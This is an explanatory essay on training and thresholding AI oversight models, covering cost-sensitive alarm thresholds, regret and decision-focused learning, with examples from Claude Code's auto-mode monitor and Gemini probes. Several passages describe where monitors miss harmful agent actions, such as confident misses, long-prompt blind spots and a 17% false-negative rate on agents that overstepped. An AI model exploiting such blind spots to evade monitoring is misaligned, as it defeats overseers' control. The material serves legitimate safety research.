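# Should AI oversight models be accurate everywhere or only where safety decisions depend on them?

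## What oversight models predict and when an error changes the decision

An oversight model is a learned model whose output people or software use to judge or steer another AI system. Developers build three main kinds. A monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for danger and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A reward model scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, so that developers can train another model towards high scores. A world model predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. People use oversight models, even though all of them make mistakes, because AI systems now produce far more than people can check by hand.

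Developers cannot remove every mistake from an oversight model, because labelled examples cost money and a model that is cheap and fast to run has limited capacity. Ordinary training uses these limited resources to lower the average error over the available data. An alternative is to focus on reducing the errors that would change what somebody does, and accept the others. How much the two approaches differ depends on how the model's predictions are used.

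### From prediction to decision

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's machine. In its auto mode, a monitor checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, and allows or blocks each one before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when an action is blocked, the agent is told why and usually finds another route, but a human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Allowing an action, blocking it and handing over to a human are safety calls, which are decisions that people or software make based on an oversight model's output.

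A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that get through. Auto mode first runs a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones, and it let through 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, the false-positive rate falls to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rises to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Because the second stage reduces one kind of error and increases the other, whether to use it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

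A reward model's scores affect which answers training makes more likely, even though they trigger no alarm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that, for GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness and multiplied the two scores. In an example with invented numbers, usable instructions for an attack score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0 and 0.6, so training favours the refusal. If the safety score for the attack instructions were 0.3 by mistake, their reward would be 0.27 and training would still favour the refusal. If the safety score were 0.8, the reward would be 0.72 and training would push the model towards helping the attacker.

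The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score, so every wrong ordering counts equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of policy (the model in training), wrong scores on answers the policy almost never gives barely affect what it learns.

A safety gate can use a world model's predictions to decide whether an agent's action should run. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer; it predicts short-term and long-term risks before an action runs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied the general design and gave the example of an agent about to publish a summary report that still contains private identifiers.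 The world model predicts the leak, the gate sends the action back, and the agent's redacted version has to pass the same check. On a benchmark of digital workflows, the gate raised the safety score of an agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a monitor outputs a probability *p* that an action is harmful, and the only options are to allow the action or send it to a human reviewer. A review has a loss of 1 whatever the reviewer finds. Allowing a harmful action has a loss of 100, and allowing a harmless one has a loss of 0. The expected loss is then 100*p* for allowing the action and 1 for reviewing it. Review has the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeds 0.01, so even an action that is 98% likely to be harmless goes to the reviewer.

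Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general formula for the threshold. It divides the extra cost of reviewing a harmless action over allowing it by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of allowing a harmful action over reviewing it. Here the two extra costs are 1 − 0 = 1 and 100 − 1 = 99, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 1/100. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes out a shorter version, which divides the false-positive cost by the sum of the two error costs. With costs of 1 and 100, this version gives 1/101 because it leaves out the cost of reviewing a harmful action.

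That slip is trivial here, but Elkan found the same confusion in a well-known dataset of loan applicants. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged. Costs need to be measured from a common baseline, and the cautious option often has the same cost however the case would have turned out.

Often, but not when the reviewer is unreliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the research vendor swapped one routine permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it; auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If a reviewer catches a share *r* of the harm, a review saves 100*rp* instead of 100*p*, and the threshold rises to 1/(100*r*). At 13.6% that is about 0.074, seven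 times higher than before. The testers were clicking through routine approvals, and a specialist who gets only flagged cases would presumably do better. Still, the right threshold depends on who sits at the other end of the alarm. (The example from here on assumes a reviewer who catches everything.)

A real alarm threshold can seem at first to put too much weight on false alarms. Google DeepMind uses probes, small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the alarm threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions 2. These weights multiply rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so Google did not necessarily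 consider a false alarm ten times worse than a missed attack. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a weighting of 50 to 5 would treat one miss as about as bad as 100 false alarms, much as in the example above.

A cost-based threshold also assumes that the monitor is calibrated, meaning that among cases given a predicted probability of *p*, the event happens in a fraction *p*. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that ranking cases correctly is not enough. A monitor that ranks them perfectly but reports a tenth of each true probability would in effect raise a threshold of 0.01 to 0.1. Developers can correct this by choosing the threshold on held-out cases, as Google did. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. Where one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that always outputs 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but would never send anything to review at a threshold of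 0.01.

### Regret, and where it is largest

Regret is the extra loss from acting on a prediction instead of making the best decision available to someone who knew the truth. Liu (2026) calls this decision loss in *Decision-Focused Learning*. In the running example, "the truth" means the true probability of harm, since even an ideal monitor could not always know how a particular action will turn out.

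If an action has a true probability of 0.6 and the monitor estimates 0.9, the action goes to review, as it should, and the regret is 0. If the true probability is 0.02 and the monitor estimates 0.005, the error is twenty times smaller (0.015 instead of 0.3), but the monitor lets the action through. Allowing it has an expected loss of 2, while a review would have had a loss of 1, so the regret is 1.

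The table adds three more cases. Its log-loss column shows how heavily ordinary training would penalise each error. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, and the column gives the model's expected log loss minus the expected log loss from predicting the true probability.

| True probability | Predicted | Size of error | Excess log loss | Safety call | Regret |
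|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.31 | review, rightly | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.013 | allow, wrongly | 1 |
| 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | allow, wrongly | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.043 | review, needlessly | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.595 | 2.5 | allow, wrongly | 59 |

Log loss, which Google's probes train on, penalises estimating a probability of 0.6 as 0.9 about 24 times as heavily as estimating 0.02 as 0.005. Squared error, another standard choice, penalises it 400 times as heavily. Regret, the expected loss from making a worse decision, is greater for the second error if only that error changes the decision.

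With *q* for the true probability, regret is |100*q* − 1| when the predicted and true values fall on opposite sides of 0.01, and zero otherwise. Errors therefore change the decision most easily near the threshold, where the regret is smallest. For example, predicting 0.009 when the true probability is 0.011 gives a regret of a tenth of a review. A needless review gives a regret of at most 1, but a confident miss, in which a plainly dangerous action is scored near zero, can give a regret of up to 99. Ordinary training discourages confident misses, as the 2.5 in the log-loss column indicates, but only to the extent that the training data contain them.

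The decision region is the set of cases in which a plausible prediction error would change the safety decision. If a monitor's estimates are commonly off by a factor of three in either direction and the threshold is 0.01, the region covers predictions from roughly 0.003 to 0.03. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a similar band around a classifier's decision boundary, in which the classifier declines to answer. Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a version of this. They accepted the probe's result when its score was high or low and passed the prompts in between, about 8% of the total, to the larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, though they caution that the error bars are wide.

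A band like this is defined by the monitor's own scores, so it excludes harmful actions that the monitor confidently scores as safe. Whether such a miss belongs to the decision region depends on what counts as a "plausible" error. An action with a score of 0.0001 is well outside the region if we judge plausibility by the monitor's apparent confidence, but inside it if we judge by audits or staged attacks that have exposed such misses before. Advice to improve the model near the threshold is therefore narrower than advice to improve it wherever an error would change the decision, and it leaves out the errors that cost 59.

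### Three meanings of "accurate everywhere"

The natural reply to all this is to ask for a model that is accurate everywhere. That can mean at least three things.

Average accuracy means a small average prediction error over the cases in the data, so common cases count most. Ordinary training aims at this and already neglects rare cases. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, each miss is a loss of 100 units, and each review is a loss of 1. A monitor that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time and has a loss of 1,000 units. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and also flags 200 harmless actions is right only 98% of the time, but its loss is 309 units, from 209 reviews and one miss. Elkan noted that a standard decision-tree method, given one common class and several rare ones, often reduces its tree to a single rule that puts every case in the common class. The problem persists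 with better models. Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models as predictors of risk in recorded agent sessions and found that a model could have good overall accuracy but detect risky actions poorly. As the models predicted further ahead, detection declined less in some of the less accurate ones.

An average also depends on the data it is taken over. The cases a model is used on can differ from the cases it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. One of Google's probes, trained without very long prompts, missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks in very long ones.

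Worst-case accuracy means a small prediction error on every possible case, which would limit regret directly. In the running example, if no prediction is off by more than 0.001, regret cannot exceed 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This bound grows with the stakes, so if the loss from a miss is a million, the same precision allows a regret of 1,000. A sample of cases cannot establish worst-case accuracy by itself, because it may omit a case with a larger error.

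The third meaning is that the prediction is good enough for any decision someone might base on it. True probabilities would meet this standard because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes, they are all that a two-way decision needs once we know how bad each kind of error is. Imperfect probabilities may be good enough for one user but not for another. Suppose the true probability is 0.0002 and the monitor estimates 0.00005. A company that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a review rightly allows the action. A company that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad should review any action with a probability above 0.0001, so relying on the monitor's estimate leads it to wrongly allow this one. World models have a similar problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two situations can be equivalent for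 predicting reward and still differ in something an agent must know to choose the safe action. Guaranteeing that imperfect predictions are good enough for many decisions at once requires separate methods.

A perfect model would satisfy all three meanings. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) make this point in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, and argue for training on the task because real models err. But an imperfect model doesn't always force a choice between the meanings. The biomedical engineer Lucas Parra and co-authors showed that if a model can represent the truth, ordinary fitting followed by a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is becomes optimal as data accumulate.

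Those conditions seldom hold for oversight models. A monitor that uses little enough compute to run on every request is probably misspecified, meaning it is too simple or has the wrong form to match the truth however much data it gets. Dangerous examples are also scarce; Anthropic had 52. With these limits, reducing error in one place can increase it elsewhere. Donti and colleagues warn that ordinary training makes these tradeoffs in ways that are largely hidden from the developer and may not suit the task.

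Because data and model capacity are limited, developers have to choose which errors to reduce first. By the standard of regret, an error's priority is how often such cases occur, times the chance that the error changes the safety decision, times how much worse the changed decision is. Some training methods target that product directly, but whether this is a good idea depends on how well the developer can estimate the first and third factors.

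## Training for good decisions instead of accurate predictions, and when it pays

In an example from Liu, a driver chooses between two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other varies with conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number *x* between 0 and 8. The driver should change routes where the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses 1, near *x* = 1. The straight line that best fits past costs crosses 1 near *x* = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever *x* is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the costs much worse but crosses 1 near *x* = 1, so a driver who relies on it makes nearly perfect choices.

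No straight line can match these costs over the whole range. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimises the average squared error, so it counts an error at *x* = 7, where the choice is obvious, as heavily as an error of the same size near *x* = 1. Decision-aware training instead picks the line whose decisions would have cost the least.

### The decision loss and its missing slope

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, turned this aim into a loss function, meaning a number that training tries to make small. Let *c* be the list of true costs, with one entry for each thing a decision can include, such as a road. The model's prediction of that list is *ĉ*. A decision *w* is a list of the same length, with a 1 for each road the driver takes and a 0 for the rest, so *c*·*w* (multiply the matching entries and add them up) is the true cost of the trip. Write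 w\*(ĉ) for the cheapest decision according to the prediction and w\*(c) for the cheapest according to the truth. The decision loss is then

c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

Both terms use the true costs. The prediction affects the loss only through the decision it leads to, so two predictions that lead to the same route have the same loss, however different they are.

In the monitor example, *c* lists the costs of allowing and of reviewing an action, and a monitor that outputs a probability *p* in effect predicts costs of 100*p* and 1. Allowing a harmful action has a decision loss of 100 − 1 = 99, and reviewing a harmless one has a loss of 1 − 0 = 1. Even an ideal monitor has some loss by this measure, because it is compared with someone who knows how each action will turn out. Liu proves that the loss above this unavoidable part equals the decision loss computed from average costs, which here is the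 regret from the previous section.

This loss is hard to train on directly because it changes only when a decision changes. Gradient descent, which trains practically all neural networks, works out how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) moved slightly, then moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the monitor gives a harmful action a 0.005 probability of being harmful and so allows it. Raising the estimate to 0.006 or even 0.009 leaves the loss at 99. The loss falls to 0 only when the estimate passes 0.01, so below that point gradient descent has no direction to follow. Averaging over a training set gives the loss more and smaller steps, but it is still flat between them.

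Even if a method could minimize the decision loss, many very different models can reach that minimum. Elmachtoub and Grigas fitted two lines to 20 observations of the costs of two roads. Any pair of lines had zero decision loss if they crossed between *x* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.9 and the correct line was higher on each side of the crossing, even if the lines passed nowhere near the data. They suggest mixing in some ordinary squared error to keep the lines sensible.

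### Substitutes that gradient descent can use

Elmachtoub and Grigas's own solution is an upper bound on the decision loss that has a slope. It takes three steps to build. Start with the decision loss for *w* = w\*(ĉ), then subtract twice the predicted cost of *w* and add twice the lowest predicted cost. Since *w* is the decision with the lowest predicted cost, the two additions cancel. Next, let *w* range over all permitted decisions and take whichever makes the expression largest, which can only raise it. Finally, replace the lowest predicted cost with ĉ·w\*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best. That cannot be lower, so the expression can again only rise. The result is the SPO+ loss:

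max over *w* of (c − 2ĉ)·w, plus 2ĉ·w\*(c), minus c·w\*(c)

This function is convex (bowl-shaped) in the prediction, so a linear model trained on it cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope is 2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c)), where 2ĉ − c is what the model would have predicted had its error been twice as large. If that prediction would still lead to the right decision, the slope is zero and training leaves the original prediction alone. Otherwise, training corrects it. SPO+ therefore builds in a safety margin, whereas the decision loss is already zero when a prediction only just falls on the right side. In ordinary two-class problems, the decision loss becomes the plain error count and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, which support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) have used for decades.

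Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, given full knowledge of how the data arise, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss. The proof assumes that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. Travel times may come close to that, but the costs in the monitor example don't, because they are usually 0 and occasionally 100. For a predicted probability of harm *p*, the SPO+ loss is 101 − 200*p* if the action is harmful and 200*p* − 1 if it is harmless, or zero where these are negative. Suppose a group of actions has a true probability of harm of 0.02, so all of them should go to review. Predicting 0.02 for them gives an average SPO+ loss of 4.88, while predicting 0.005 gives an average of 2. Training on SPO+ would therefore push the monitor to allow these actions, along with all others less than 50% likely to be harmful.

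When there are only two options, this is easy to fix with an ordinary classification loss that weights errors on harmful actions 99 times as heavily as errors on harmless ones. But the example shows the risk of training a monitor on a loss designed for planning routes without changing it.

The missing slope is less of a problem when a decision is a matter of degree. A grid operator deciding how much electricity to generate, for example, will schedule slightly more if the forecast rises slightly. Donti and colleagues use this by differentiating through the decision. For each training case, the model makes a forecast, a solver finds the schedule with the lowest expected cost under that forecast, and the schedule's real cost is calculated from the demand that actually occurred. Training then requires working out how a small change in the model's parameters would have changed the real cost. By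 the chain rule, this is the effect of the schedule on the cost times the effect of the parameters on the schedule. The second effect is harder to calculate. Donti and colleagues get it by differentiating the equations that hold at any best schedule, where, roughly, no small permitted change would reduce the expected cost. This gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

The researchers trained the method on seven years of real grid data and tested it on the following 1.75 years. The penalty for a shortage was 100 times the penalty for an excess, and the schedule could change by only a limited amount from one hour to the next. The forecasts came from a small neural network and assumed that errors follow a bell curve of constant width, which the researchers knew to be false. Training on the cost of the schedules lowered that cost by 38.6% compared with training on squared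 error, although training on squared error produced more accurate forecasts.

Donti and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which kept squared error but periodically gave more weight to training cases with costly outcomes. Their full method beat it by only 8.6%. If both percentages are reductions relative to the competing method, reweighting alone had already cut the cost by about 33%, which is most of the gain. However, reweighting's results varied a lot between runs, and it works only where each case has its own cost.

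*TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns the weights instead of setting them by hand. An inner loop fits the model to a weighted squared error, in which the weights can differ between cases and between the quantities predicted. An outer loop measures how good the model's decisions are and adjusts the weights to improve them. The decisions affect the model only through the weights, so a model that predicts everything correctly is still the best possible one whatever the weights are. The weights only change which errors a limited model makes.

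One test in the TaskMet paper shows how badly ordinary fitting can perform. The task was to pick the most valuable of 50 items, where an item's true value was 10*x*³ − 6.5*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. The model was a straight line through zero. On a scale where picking at random scores 0 and picking perfectly scores 1, the least-squares line scored −0.96. It slopes gently downwards (the slope works out to −0.5), so it ranks items near *x* = −1 highest, and those are the worst. TaskMet scored 0.96, though its average squared error was higher, at 2.89 against 2.30. Most of that increase was unnecessary for the decision, because a line with a barely positive slope would have picked the same items with an error of about 2.37.

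On the same problem, training on decision quality alone averaged 0.61 and varied widely between runs, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to some runs getting trapped in poor solutions. In a test on choosing websites to advertise on, training on decision quality alone made the best decisions, scoring 0.91 against 0.83 for TaskMet and 0.54 for squared error. But its prediction error was about 17 times that of ordinary fitting, while TaskMet's was a little over twice as high. In a test on choosing a portfolio of shares, TaskMet and squared error tied at 0.33. Good portfolios depended on accurate forecasts of the shares generally, so there was little to gain from prioritising some errors over others.

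More recently, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) introduced PEAR, a method that trains a model using only the part of its prediction error that affects the decision. For example, suppose a fixed budget is to be divided among three options, and a model overestimates their costs by 3, 1 and 2. The average overestimate of 2 makes every option look worse by the same amount, so it cannot affect the division. Only the remainder, 1, −1 and 0, can. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds generally for decisions that change smoothly. Ordinary training on squared error corrects the whole error ĉ − c. The slope of the regret is the same error after removing every component that the constraints on the decision make irrelevant and rescaling the rest by how sharply costs rise in each direction. PEAR computes this slope directly, without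 differentiating through a solver.

The proof assumes that a small change in the prediction does not change which constraints bind, for example by using up a budget that previously had slack. It also assumes curved costs, which either-or decisions lack, so Lee and colleagues add a small artificial curvature for those. The training signal can still be weak, so they also offer an option to put back some of the error that the projection removed. The method may therefore still need ordinary prediction error where the decision loss is flattest.

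The experiment compared the methods on finding the lowest-cost path across a five-by-five grid with 40 roads. Each method trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, but the true costs followed a polynomial. A higher-degree polynomial curves more sharply, so a linear model fits it less well. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs.

| Degree of the true relationship | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
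|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

The difference between SPO+ and PEAR is well within the variation between runs. The gap between both of them and squared error is not, at least from degree 4 upwards, and it widens as the linear model becomes less suitable. At degree 8, squared error took about 9 seconds to train, PEAR 38 and SPO+ 43. Random variation in the costs narrows the advantage: when Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, the figures for degree 8 became 20.7% for squared error, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for PEAR. (In all these runs, the start and destination stayed the same after training.)

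### Correct models and wrong ones

A linear model fits a degree-8 polynomial poorly, so decision-aware training can easily beat ordinary fitting there. The more general question is how the two compare when the model is roughly or exactly right. Ordinary fitting here means maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Training a monitor on log loss is one example.

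*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for decisions with smooth, nonlinear objectives. When the model is misspecified, decision-aware training leads to better decisions. With unlimited data, it finds the parameters that give the best decisions the model is capable of, while maximum likelihood finds the parameters that match the data best overall, as in the two-route example. If those parameters lead to worse decisions, more data of the same kind will not help.

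When some setting of the parameters matches the truth exactly, ordinary fitting by maximum likelihood and decision-aware training both converge to that setting, and they differ only in how much chance variation in the data affects their estimates. Near the best decision, regret grows roughly with the square of the error in the parameters. Maximum likelihood has the lower regret because, as data accumulate, it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an estimate can be. In fact, for any given level of regret, it is no more likely than decision-aware training to exceed that level. The proof requires plenty of data, and costs smooth enough that the decision shifts gradually with the parameters.

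Taken literally, this result implies that decision-aware training should practically always win once there is enough data, because practically every model is slightly wrong. Yet a model that is wrong in the tenth decimal place can hardly call for a different method from one that is exactly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, addresses this problem by measuring misspecification as how much worse decisions are with the best-fitting parameters than with the best-deciding ones when data are unlimited. It then splits the regret of each approach into a series of terms, starting with the largest. For a misspecified model, the two largest terms are never bigger under decision-aware training than under ordinary fitting, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit".

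The largest of these is a minimum regret that remains even with unlimited data. If that minimum is 2 for decision-aware training and 5 for ordinary fitting, then with enough data, regret will almost certainly be below 4 with decision-aware training and above 4 with ordinary fitting. But when models are nearly correct, ordinary fitting can make extremely large regrets rarer, which may matter more to people who oversee AI systems than the typical result.

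### Nearly correct models

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) examines how nearly correct a model has to be by comparing its misspecification, meaning how wrong the model is, with the noise in the data. The error from having a limited sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. To keep the two sources of error comparable as *n* grows, the paper lets the misspecification shrink too, at an adjustable rate. This is a mathematical device for studying what happens when both errors are small and neither is negligible, and it doesn't imply that reality changes with the size of the sample.

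If the misspecification is small compared with the sampling error, ordinary fitting has the lowest regret. If it is large, decision-aware training does better, and choosing the decision that would have had the lowest loss on past data, without using a model, does better still. In between, the best method depends on the problem, because the methods trade bias (being off in a consistent direction) against variance (being thrown off by chance). Ordinary fitting has the least variance and the most bias, using no model has the least bias and the most variance, and decision-aware training is between them on both.

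Lan and colleagues checked this on a standard stock-ordering problem, in which a shop must order goods before it knows the demand. They set the cost of an unsold item at 5 and of an unmet order at 1, and modeled demand as a bell curve. Ordinary fitting did best when the true demand was very close to a bell curve and worst when it was far from one. In between, decision-aware training had the lowest regret of the three methods.

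They also found that a misspecified model does not bias the decision, to a first approximation, if the truth departs from the model in a direction that adjusting its parameters can imitate. This holds even though no parameter setting reproduces the truth exactly. So evidence that a model is misspecified does not by itself show that its decisions will suffer.

The same model with the same defect can fall into either of these cases, depending on how much training data it has. With a hundred examples, the sampling error may be so large that the defect hardly matters, and ordinary fitting is the better choice. With a million, the sampling error is a hundred times smaller, and the defect may be the main source of error. For oversight models, then, the limited capacity described in the previous section is a reason to train for the decision, but the shortage of dangerous examples is a reason not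 to.

### Why plain prediction can learn faster

The comparisons so far concern decisions that shift gradually. For all-or-nothing decisions, such as a safety call to allow or block, there is a separate argument for ordinary fitting. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) starts from the fact that a prediction error does harm only if it is larger than the gap between the best option and the next best. Usually, few cases have a very small gap. Suppose cases are spread evenly around the boundary and predictions are off by about *e*. Then the share of cases decided wrongly is roughly proportional to *e*. Each wrong decision also adds regret (the loss from choosing the worse option) of at most about *e*, because the two options were nearly equal. The total regret is therefore proportional to *e*². If the model is correct, ordinary fitting on *n* training examples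 shrinks *e* in proportion to 1/√*n*, and so shrinks the regret in proportion to 1/*n*.

Decision-aware training also benefits when close cases are rare, but less than ordinary fitting does. Under the same conditions, Hu and colleagues show that its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Cutting the regret to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with decision-aware training, compared with ten times as much with ordinary fitting.

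Their simplest example shows why. The outcome *Y* equals *x* plus random noise, the right decision depends on whether *x* is above or below 0, and the model has to learn that switching point. Ordinary regression uses the size of every outcome, including those far from the switching point, because they all help locate the line. Decision-aware training only compares the total losses from different switching points. Two candidates that lie between the same neighbouring observations lead to identical decisions on all the data, so it cannot distinguish them. In 500 simulated repetitions at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048, regret fell with sample size almost exactly as the theory predicts, with exponents of −1.02 for ordinary fitting and −0.67 for decision-aware training.

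The argument's weak point is that outcomes far from the boundary help only if the model correctly describes how they relate to outcomes near it. In the two-route example, fitting the observations at high values of *x* made the line wrong near *x* = 1. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the model can represent the truth. They also assume that exact ties between options practically never occur, and that a model which is accurate on average cannot be wildly wrong in some small region. That last condition is hard for a monitor to meet when it has to catch rare attacks.

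The advantage of ordinary fitting also depends on how many cases lie near the boundary. Without any limit on that number, both approaches are guaranteed only the slower rate of 1/√*n*. The advantage grows if there is a clear gap around the boundary with no cases in it.

Hu and colleagues also object to SPO+. It is guaranteed to lead to the best decisions only if the model can represent the truth, and they expect ordinary fitting to do better in that situation. When the model is misspecified, the evidence for SPO+ comes from experiments such as the one in the table above. Those experiments are fairly consistent, so this is a gap in the theory more than a reason to doubt the method.

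### Which case large neural monitors resemble

A large neural network can represent a huge range of relationships, which suggests that it is closer to a correct model than to a straight line. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Hu and colleagues, which again used a five-by-five grid. The true costs followed a degree-5 polynomial, and the researchers trained three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 examples. With a linear model that included all the right polynomial terms, ordinary fitting did better than SPO+. With a plain linear model, SPO+ did better, though its regret could still be high. The third was a kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth relationship given enough data. It could not represent the true costs exactly, but with ordinary fitting its regret fell towards zero and was only slightly worse than the correct model's. Its regret was higher with SPO+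 than with ordinary fitting.

If neural monitors behave like the kernel model, developers should train them as usual, set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is, and spend any spare effort on a more capable model. The resemblance is plausible, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

The experiment may slightly favour ordinary fitting, because training the kernel model on SPO+ was so demanding that Hu and colleagues had to switch to an approximate method above 500 examples. Other flexible models have given the opposite result. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, Donti and colleagues trained a nonlinear model that could represent the truth. Decision-aware training won because maximum likelihood needed more data to find the truth, and until it did, its errors were ones that harmed the task. Elmachtoub and Grigas report that a linear model trained with SPO+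 beat random forests (a flexible method that averages many decision trees) at finding shortest paths, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear. Evidently, a model that can represent the truth still needs enough data to find it, and data on dangerous behaviour are scarce.

The case for decision-aware training may also depend on the monitor's size. A language model with billions of parameters that reads an agent's whole transcript might resemble the kernel model. A small probe on another model's internal activity, like those Google uses for Gemini, is often closer to the plain linear model, since it can only combine features that the other model computes. Many developers use both, with the small monitor filtering what goes to the large one. The case for decision-aware training would then be strongest for the small monitor.

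The number of cases near a monitor's threshold also can't be read directly from its scores, because the theory concerns the true probabilities. Only about 8% of prompts fell in the uncertain band of Google's probe. This suggests that most cases are clear, which would favour ordinary fitting, but the band leaves out any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

None of these experiments involved monitors of AI systems, and their problems, which involved grids, stock orders and share portfolios, only loosely resemble monitoring. A monitor's decision is much simpler than choosing a path through 40 roads, so it doesn't need most of the machinery for differentiating through solvers. Decision-aware training for a monitor is mainly a matter of choosing weights, which set how much more an error on one action counts than an error on another. Developers can easily test the weights by training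 the same monitor with and without them, setting each version's threshold on held-out cases, and comparing the harm from wrong safety decisions. They should repeat the comparison as labels accumulate, because the result may differ between a few dozen dangerous examples and ten thousand.

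## Predictions that must serve many decisions at once

Training a monitor for one safety decision works only while that decision stays the same. A company may also use one risk score for several decisions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it sends an action to human review when the probability of harm exceeds 0.01, blocks the action above 0.2, files an incident report above 0.5 and suspends the user's account above 0.9. The thresholds differ because wrongly suspending an account does more damage than an unnecessary review. They also change. If reviewers become scarce and each review costs five times as much, the review threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

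A monitor trained for a decision threshold of 0.01 may be useless at 0.9, and a monitor that is accurate everywhere is not achievable. A compromise is to choose a range of decisions in advance and train a score that works reasonably well for all of them.

### When the threshold moves

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tamoxifen, a drug that guidelines often recommend to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold. The guidelines disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers trained two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and tuned one of them to a threshold of 2%. Between 1.66% and 3%, the average loss from the tuned version's decisions was 18% lower than from the ordinary version's. Tuning did harm at thresholds further away, and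 the tuned version's squared error over all thresholds from 0 to 1 was 58% higher.

Content moderation has a similar problem, because platforms differ in how strict they are. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, collected 4,000 test cases, half of them prompts and half responses, and had annotators sort them into five tiers of severity. A strict platform would remove everything above the lowest tier, and a loose one only the top two tiers. The researchers tested existing moderation models under each policy, after choosing a new threshold for each on separate data. On prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 under the strict policy and 67.1 under the loose one. (The measure is F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful.)

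Part of that drop occurs because harmful items made up half of the test under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. Even a model that flagged everything would fall from 66.7 to 40. A more informative comparison is with the researchers' own model, FlexGuard, which predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 100. FlexGuard scored 84.0 under the strict policy, barely beating Qwen3Guard, but its 78.3 under the loose policy was 11 points higher than Qwen3Guard's score.

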